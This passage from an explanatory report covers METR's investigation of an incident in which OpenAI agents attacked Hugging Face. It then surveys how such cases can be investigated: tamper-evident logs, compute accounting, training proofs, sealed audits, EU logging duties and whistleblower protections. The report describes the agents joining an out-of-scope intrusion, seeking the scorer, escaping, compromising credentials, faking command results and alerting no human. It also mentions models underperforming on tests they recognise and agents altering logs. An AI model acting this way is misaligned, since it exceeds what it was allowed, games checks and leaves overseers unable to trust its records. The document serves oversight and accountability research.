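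METR had better evidence on this point. An agent may take the same actions whether it is searching private datasets for solutions or for information about the scorer, but its reasoning can show which it wants. METR's analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The 60 per cent figure is therefore only a rough estimate, though the agents' interest in the scorer is well supported.

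Hugging Face also had no evidence from inside OpenAI's systems. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model had attacked it. The day after the full timeline appeared, Willison wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had escaped. Hugging Face could describe only its own part of the incident, but The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

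### Was it a good precedent?

METR wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for similar independent investigations. Critics thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow. Some said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR back after the next incident. They thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny.

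METR stands by its conclusions but admits, as it did with its Frontier Risk Report, that its relations with developers affected some of its decisions. In this investigation, it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents.

The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. Hundreds of its agents joined an attack that they often recognised as out of scope, and none alerted a human. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI used its power to redact to make a damning report mild. The report's narrow scope seems a more serious limitation, because even a fully candid account of one week of the agents' behaviour cannot explain what caused it.

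METR itself had set a much higher standard in July, before the investigation began. The Decoder lists the access METR wanted for a thorough inquiry, and the table compares that list with what OpenAI provided.

| Access for a full inquiry | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
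| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Most of the relevant transcripts from 7 to 13 July, and one earlier transcript |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; causes in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining a model without parts of its data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

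The investigators' best evidence came from transcripts and interviews, which they could use to establish what happened. They had almost no evidence to establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR hadn't seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope, so METR's findings aren't confirmation of OpenAI's.

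One critic wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if necessary. Investigators with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back, and could choose their own dates and questions. Such inquiries are slow, so a short voluntary investigation like METR's could come first, if the company has to preserve the evidence for a compulsory one later. In this case the evidence would include the internal model, which OpenAI says it has encrypted and closed to its researchers.

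## Logs and records that the suspect cannot quietly change

OpenAI had held the records of the Hugging Face attack for more than two weeks when METR's investigators first visited. A tamper-evident log would have removed one of their doubts, because it lets other people detect changes to old entries, though it doesn't prevent those changes. Brundage and colleagues expect such logs throughout a company only at their highest assurance level, although the basic technique is simple and decades old.

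### A chain of three entries

The technique relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called the file's fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one.

In a hash chain, software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Suppose a developer logs how many safety tests its model failed each day. In place of a real hash function, this example multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the day's failures and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 10 as the previous fingerprint.

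| Entry | Failures | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday | 2 | 10 × 7 + 2 = 72 | 72 |
| 2. Tuesday | 9 | 72 × 7 + 9 = 513 | 13 |
| 3. Wednesday | 1 | 13 × 7 + 1 = 92 | 92 |

On Thursday the developer changes Tuesday's 9 to 0. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 04 for Tuesday, but the log still shows 13. The developer can replace the 13 with 04, but then Wednesday's fingerprint is wrong, because 4 × 7 + 1 is 29, not 92. If the developer changes that too, every fingerprint fits, and the log looks as if the model failed no tests on Tuesday.

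A computer can rewrite a long chain quickly, so the chain protects the record only if someone outside the developer's control already holds the latest fingerprint. If a regulator received 92 on Wednesday evening and the log later ends in 29, the regulator can tell that the log was changed. The regulator needs to keep only that one number, because it depends on every entry before it. Under the toy rule, the developer could still hide the change by replacing Wednesday's entry with 64, since 4 × 7 + 64 is 92. A real hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a replacement.

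The regulator can learn almost nothing about the entries from their fingerprint, as long as the software adds a long random number to each entry. Otherwise someone could guess the number of failures and check the guess against the fingerprint. A developer can therefore deposit fingerprints every day without revealing trade secrets. An inspector can later use them to hold the developer to a complete list of records before choosing which to read.

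The developer can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last deposit. With monthly deposits, it has up to a month to do so. It could also keep several versions of its log, deposit a fingerprint for each and later produce the most flattering one. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one chain from each developer.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of a public tamper-evident log protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Someone who obtains a false certificate can impersonate the site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Attackers used some of them to intercept the Gmail connections of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed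 the intrusion weeks before the public learned of it.

Google's engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Major browsers now reject certificates that lack these promises. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

These logs arrange fingerprints in a tree instead of a single chain. The software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains at the top. The log has to supply only about 20 fingerprints to prove that one certificate is among a million. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so people who watch a log need to compare the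 top fingerprints they receive.

In September 2015, Google found unrequested certificates for its own domain in the public logs. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued them. Symantec said employees had created them for internal tests, and at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

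Symantec may not have known about the others when it reported the 23. Even so, someone with only its first report would have had no reason to doubt the number, but Google could refute it without inside access to the company. The logs were incomplete because Google's Chrome browser then required logging only for a premium type of certificate. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

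Certificate Transparency works well partly because an unlogged certificate is nearly useless to its holder. Website owners also know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise false ones. By contrast, a developer can learn from a safety test that it never logged, and outsiders don't know how many tests to expect.

A regulator could copy the first advantage by accepting a test result only if the developer had already logged the start of the test. Many medical journals similarly require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. The developer would then have to log every test it might want to cite, including those that turned out badly, so readers would know how many attempts the developer made to get a published pass.

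### Who writes the entry, and who would miss it

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry hasn't changed since someone outside received its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true. If an agent fakes the result of a command before the software records it, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the log preserves the fake result.

Such a log also can't show that the developer recorded everything, because an event that nobody recorded doesn't leave a gap in the entry numbers the way a deleted entry does.

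A fingerprint also can't restore a record that someone has destroyed. When OpenAI replaced its software store on 6 July, it erased the agents' earlier messages. A fingerprint taken the day before would have shown whether a surviving copy was genuine, but not what the agents wrote. It could still have helped, because a developer's failure to produce a record is much more suspicious when there is proof that the record existed.

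An investigator therefore needs to know who wrote each entry, on whose machine, and who would notice if it were missing.

| Who keeps the log | What it can show | How it can mislead | Who could notice a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Its plans, its reasons and its own account of each step | The agent can invent steps or leave them out | The developer, if separate software also records the agent's commands |
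| The developer | Commands, network traffic, test runs and jobs on its computers | Staff choose what to record and when to delete it | Other staff, or an auditor with a matching record from elsewhere |
| A cloud provider | Which customer used how many chips, and when | The provider may not know what the customer was calculating | An auditor who compares its bills with the developer's logs |
| An affected organisation | What reached its own systems | It sees only its own part and may have embarrassing failures to hide | An auditor who has the agents' transcripts |

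Only the agent's own log contains its reasoning. An agent with administrator access may be able to alter the developer's log as well as its own. The developer can reduce this risk by recording each command on a separate machine, which the agent can't reach, before the agent sees the result.

Third-party records are valuable because the developer can't edit them. Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done on its own systems without waiting for OpenAI. Cloud providers are less independent than a victim such as Hugging Face, because some have a stake in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply computing to Anthropic and have invested in it. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, so someone investigating Google may have no outside provider to ask. Investigators should promptly ask whoever holds relevant records to preserve them, because companies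 routinely delete old logs.

### Accounting for computing power

Training a large model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide completely. Compute accounting systematically tracks how a company uses its computing power, to check that the company did what it said and didn't run a large training job in secret.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours. The developer's logs attribute 120 million to declared training, 70 million to serving customers and 20 million to idle time and repairs. That leaves 6 million chip-hours, or just under 3 per cent, unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for

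$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. A small gap in the accounts of a very large developer could therefore hide a training run of nearly 10²⁵ operations.

The sum works only if the auditor knows how many chips the developer uses. A developer that rents another 10,000 chips under a different company's name can still present accounts that balance. Purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills can help the auditor check the total.

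The auditor also has to check that each job was labeled correctly. A developer could hide a forbidden run by logging it as customer service, which would leave no time unaccounted for.

Brundage and colleagues call effective compute accounting technically challenging. In lighter audits, they expect auditors to take most claims about computing use on trust.

### Proving what went into a model

An inspector can check a developer's claims about a training job by repeating part of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* relies on the fact that the data, settings and random numbers used up to any point in training almost exactly determine the model's weights at that point. If the inspector has a fingerprint of the weights from one of the developer's chips, the developer must produce a training record that leads to those weights.

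Repeating the whole training run would cost about as much as the original. The inspector can instead start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training up to the next saved copy, and check the result against that copy. According to the paper, developers will probably refuse to reveal their data and weights, so the inspector would have to do this without seeing them directly.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used the term "proof of training data" for any method that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a given set of weights. In their version, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers it will use, so it can't choose convenient ones afterwards. The outsider also uses the fact that a model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them. If the developer says it trained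 on a document at a certain point but the weights saved then don't show this effect, the claim is doubtful.

In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving ownership of a model. But the effect is better at confirming that the developer used the declared data than at revealing secret additions, which matter more to an investigator who suspects concealment. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all the expected signs of having seen the declared documents even if the developer secretly added others.

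Liu and Sharma apply a hash chain to training. At every step, software records fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after the step. It signs the record and links it to the previous one. It also reruns randomly selected steps to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded change.

This would be more likely to catch a developer who forges many steps. In the simplest case, each step has a 1 per cent chance of being repeated by the software, and a repeat always exposes a forgery. The chance of missing every forgery then falls from 99 per cent for one forged step to about 5 per cent for 300. The fingerprints add further protection, because any change to the weights that preserves the fingerprints has to alter many weights at once.

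With this method, training a model with 2 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. An earlier approach that gave a full mathematical proof of every step took up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million parameters. But some models with public weights have about a trillion parameters, and training on that scale could create problems that Liu and Sharma's tests didn't reveal.

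Their practical version also needs more trust than the theory. A program on the developer's own computers signs the records, and its code is scrambled to prevent the developer from copying or altering it. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't defeat this protection. That may be reasonable for their intended use, researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but a large AI company trying to hide a dangerous model would have far more resources and a stronger motive.

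The method also assumes that the developer publishes at least the final model's weights. Even then, a valid record covers only one model, so an inspector would also need compute accounting to check whether the developer trained a second one elsewhere.

### Hardware that vouches for itself

Another way to avoid relying on the developer's software is to have the chip certify what it runs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how this works in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. This is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Its memory is encrypted, so the machine's owner can't simply read it.

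The enclave keeps a fingerprint of the code and data loaded into it, usually computed with a hash chain. An outsider can check this fingerprint through a process called remote attestation, which starts with sending the processor a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and the fingerprint, signed with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number proves the report is new, and the signature proves it came from a genuine chip.

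An attested log can show that a particular program wrote it, which an ordinary hash chain can't. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. For AAL-4 audits, Brundage and colleagues want inspectors to take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Attestation also reveals nothing about chips the developer never mentioned.

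Ordinary logs can record a model's name beside its output, but the name could be wrong. Attestation of the machine doesn't always establish which model wrote a particular answer either. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a complementary technique, called SVIP, that aims to verify this from the model itself.

### Audits in a sealed environment

Secure enclaves can also help when a developer won't give its model to an auditor and the auditor won't give its test questions to the developer. Both load their material into an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the result. The developer can't alter the score, and it can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them.

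*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system in which an enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, then publishes it in a public log. If the service also runs in an enclave, customers can receive a similar statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the audited model. This would keep a developer from passing an audit with one model and secretly serving another.

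The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The enclave had little memory and no graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models, so they used a compressed version of the model. It answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. A customer who receives the uncompressed model therefore can't assume that the audited score applies exactly.

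The enclave was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At the study's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor. The study also gives a figure of 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this is the cost of an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

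Participants in the test have to trust Amazon, which made the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so readers can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But this makes leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the questions.

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also ran a trial of a sealed audit, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as small, with a public model standing in for Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the questions were also public, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but neither side had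 any confidential material at risk.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides, which it called the world's first of its kind. The test used confidential benchmarks to evaluate a version of Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The partners included OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. This is an advance on testing GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the method can handle Google's largest models or long tests of AI agents that use outside software.

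A sealed audit protects the test from the developer, but a model that recognises the questions as a test can still underperform or behave unusually well. The enclave will then certify a misleading score. Secrecy can also make this harder to investigate, because an auditor who receives only the final score can't read the answers or study the model's internals.

### Logging duties in the European Union

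Most of these techniques are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some logs compulsory. Its *Article 12* requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, its logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

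Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

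| High-risk systems covered | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

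Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties, which were not postponed, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The logging rules apply to these models only when a company builds them into a high-risk system. The rules probably wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and not selling them for a high-risk use.

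Even where the rules apply, neither article requires a tamper-evident log or a fingerprint held by someone else. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for an investigation into concealment. In the Volkswagen case, sixteen months passed between the report on the road tests and the official notice of violation. A company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have lawfully deleted them by then.

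The logs may also miss important decisions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that lists of inputs, outputs and errors are inadequate when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. If an official approved a system's recommendation without reading it, the log would show only that a human had approved it.

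The July amendment gives regulators more leverage over companies that withhold records. The EU's AI Office, which supervises many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company answers a formal request. But the office will often need a record that the company didn't write, or an insider who knows what is missing, to prove that an answer was incomplete.

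## Whistleblowers and other insiders

An outside investigator who asks a company for "all relevant records" has little way of telling whether the reply is complete. Someone who worked there may know, for example, that the safety team ran a second round of tests in March, which folder holds the results and who decided not to publish them. The investigator can then ask for that folder, and the company has to produce it, refuse or lie. The best-known insiders are whistleblowers, who report hidden wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, but a former employee can also help just by explaining which records a team normally keeps.

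An insider can help without having seen the results, by reporting that they exist. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 developers had bad models, half of the developers had conclusive evidence, and 33 per cent of the silent developers had bad models. If developers always publish good results and an employee reliably reports that a silent developer has conclusive evidence, the probability that its model is bad rises from 33 to 100 per cent. If developers keep half of their good results confidential for other reasons, the report raises the probability only from 25 to 33 per cent.

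### The chance that a secret comes out

If *n* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for sampling records. With 200 people and a yearly probability of 0.5 per cent each, the chance is 63 per cent. With ten people, it is 5 per cent. The last column below shows how a year without a leak should change an initial 20 per cent estimate that the company is hiding something.

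| People who know | Chance of a leak within 1 year | Within 5 years | Estimate after a year of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 22% | 19% |
| 50 | 22% | 71% | 16% |
| 200 | 63% | 99% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

The argument that "someone would have talked" is therefore strong when a thousand people share a secret and almost worthless when only ten do. A company can exploit this by compartmentalising the work so that 200 people contribute but only ten understand the whole. This works better against gossip than against an investigator who can combine fragments of information. An engineer who knows only that a large computing job ran under a misleading label has no story for a newspaper, but that fact would be useful to an auditor checking the company's use of computing power.

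The weakest part of the model is its assumption that people decide independently whether to speak, because colleagues have the same employer, similar contracts and often a stake in the same share price. Suppose that in half of all companies each person has a 1 per cent yearly chance of speaking, while in the other half nobody ever speaks. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 200 people reveals the secret within a year falls from 63 to 43 per cent, and it never rises above 50 per cent however long the reader waits. Even after many years of silence, a reader who began with a 20 per cent estimate that there was a secret should lower it only to 11 per cent.

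Events at Anthropic in September 2026 suggest that people's decisions to speak do depend on each other. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a colleague wrote in a group chat that it was what they had all been saying, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff at several companies then began pressing their executives to pause development. Many people had privately held the same view, and his resignation encouraged some of them to act at once. But Coxon voiced an opinion about risk, and people may be slower to follow a colleague who discloses a confidential fact.

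In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used a similar model to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He estimated the leak rate from known scandals, and his lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret shared by 200 people would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. The model can therefore support opposite conclusions about a secret of this size, depending on the leak rate, which nobody has measured for AI companies.

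Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which biases the estimated leak rate upward. If 30 of 100 similar secrets emerge within five years and the other 70 never do, a historian who studies only the 30 will find a much higher leak rate than the true one. Choosing the lowest rate among exposed scandals doesn't remove this bias. Grimes also counted the whole staff of the US National Security Agency as party to the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, which makes the estimated rate per person too low if far fewer people knew about it.

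As set out in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, his formula also understates the probability of a leak for large groups, because it treats the yearly probability as a continuous rate. For the 200 people above, it gives 47 per cent instead of 63, and it can't exceed 63 per cent in the first year even if a million people know.

A fixed leak rate also leaves out people's reasons for speaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by leaving. On this view, a company can lower *p* with contracts and threats, and the law can raise it with protection and rewards. Tripling *p* from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 5 to 14 per cent for a group of ten, and from 63 to 95 per cent for a group of 200.

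### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best data on insiders come from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, detected less of the fraud than people expected. Employees, journalists and industry regulators detected much of it.

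In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with finding 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators with 16 per cent and the media with 14 per cent. People with an official duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of the cases before a 2002 reform of corporate law, and slightly more than half afterwards. The study shares one limitation with Grimes's, since it includes only frauds that somebody reported. It therefore can't show whether employees are especially likely to know about frauds that nobody ever reports.

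Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under a US law on fraud against the government, a private person can bring a qui tam suit and keep part of any money the government recovers. These suits are especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare also differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The 2007 draft found no increase in frivolous suits, a possible drawback of offering rewards.

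Without such rewards, employees seem to end up worse off for speaking up. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having to accept significantly different duties. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the role of monetary incentives "should be expanded".

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

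OpenAI once gave departing employees a strong financial reason to stay silent. It asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting about $2 million at risk, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites an online post claiming that more than 500 former employees had signed.

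After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but even an unused threat can keep people quiet. If 500 former employees had each had an independent 0.5 per cent yearly chance of speaking, an outsider would have had a 92 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of them within a year. Under the agreement, their silence was much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was hiding anything.

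In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven of them, including Kokotajlo, signed by name. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to promote open criticism and to promise not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection isn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

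One of the seven, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models. No outside test of those models could have revealed this, but an auditor could check the claim against OpenAI's old access settings.

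### Departures and anonymous accounts since 2025

Several researchers have since resigned with public warnings. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril", as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports. Coxon resigned in September. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly said he was right, and US lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). In October David Robinson, a former safety worker at OpenAI, criticised its culture in an essay and called for safety measures closer to those of the nuclear industry, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

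Most of these statements are judgements about how dangerous AI is or how well a company is behaving. The judgement of someone who has used unreleased models deserves some weight, but an investigator can't check it against a record. Much of what Mills (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* is also judgement. More than two dozen sources told her that the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about unreleased models. But if many of the sources had seen the same internal results, their number is much better evidence that the worry is widespread than that it is justified.

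Some anonymous accounts are more specific. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns through journalists. In one, people at OpenAI said that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. An investigator can check both claims by asking for the date of each test and the model version tested, and can ask every other developer for the same information.

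OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five. These two companies may have more to hide, but their staff may also be more willing to talk, or journalists may contact them more often. AIWI selected its cases from more than 70 and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them, so the collection can't show which company conceals the most.

AIWI also describes six named whistleblowers, four of whom worked at Facebook, Google, Microsoft or Tesla on matters that had little to do with the largest language models. All six raised their concerns internally first, and some change at the company followed in every case. Cases in which nothing happened are less likely to become known, so these six don't show how often whistleblowing leads to change. The personal consequences varied. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but he still has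 no job.

Anonymity offers less protection than it used to. In February 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages, emails and documents, to find out which employees had had access to the information. Companies have good reasons to trace some leaks, such as the theft of model weights. Such a tool works best when few people knew the secret, so compartmentalisation both reduces the number of possible whistleblowers and makes each of them easier to identify. An investigator can lower the risk to a source by requesting a whole class of records from the company, so that the request doesn't reveal which document the source described.

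### Surveys of laboratory staff

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many AI workers know something troubling and keep it to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

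How much the 82 per cent figure means depends on how many people the agency asked and how many replied. If it had invited 1,000 people and 100 had answered, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent, because people who have stayed quiet may be especially keen to fill in such a survey, or especially afraid to. The question is also so broad that someone who didn't challenge an optimistic accuracy figure counts the same as someone who didn't mention a dangerous model. Until the sample and the response rate are public, the figure is weak evidence about AI developers.

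AIWI and Coventry University designed a more careful survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether staff know how to raise concerns and what stops them from doing so, and AIWI plans to publish a report. To exclude outsiders, the survey relies partly on trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could easily answer. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and the survey records no IP addresses. This protects respondents, but it makes it hard to check who they are or what share of each company's staff they represent.

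Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, said the engineers she interviewed knew and cared about ethical risks but suffered professionally for raising them. Interviews can explain why people stay silent but not how many do.

Outsiders can more easily find out whether a company discloses how its reporting system works. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found in 2025 that five of six leading developers didn't publish their whistleblowing policies. Some have since published them. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven developers disclose and found that they differ widely in what staff may report, how well the policy protects them and how independently complaints are reviewed. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

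### What the law protects

The table compares the main rules as they stood in late 2026. None of them pays whistleblowers a reward.

| Rules | Who gets protection | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law; violations of SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
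| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of any law or regulation, including SB 53 | Government agencies, or someone inside the company | In force |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
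| The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger from AI | Federal regulators, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company | Pending in early November 2026 |

In California, an insider's protection depends largely on whether they count as a covered employee under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research institute LawAI, calls the term ambiguous. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies. An engineer on another team who happens to see the results may not, and would then have protection only for reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 also applies only to people whose employment contract is under California law, so it doesn't protect staff in London or Zurich.

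The law sets a high threshold for the danger itself. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below this threshold. Even if it had met the threshold, an OpenAI employee who noticed the attack and warned Hugging Face directly would probably have had no protection under SB 53, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include the victim of an incident.

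SB 53 covers some concealment by AI systems. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Employees responsible for managing that risk are covered employees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that officers or directors accused in the report don't receive them. These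 duties create dated records, including quarterly summaries that an auditor can ask for. A company that received a report about a problem in March can't later claim that it didn't know about it until June.

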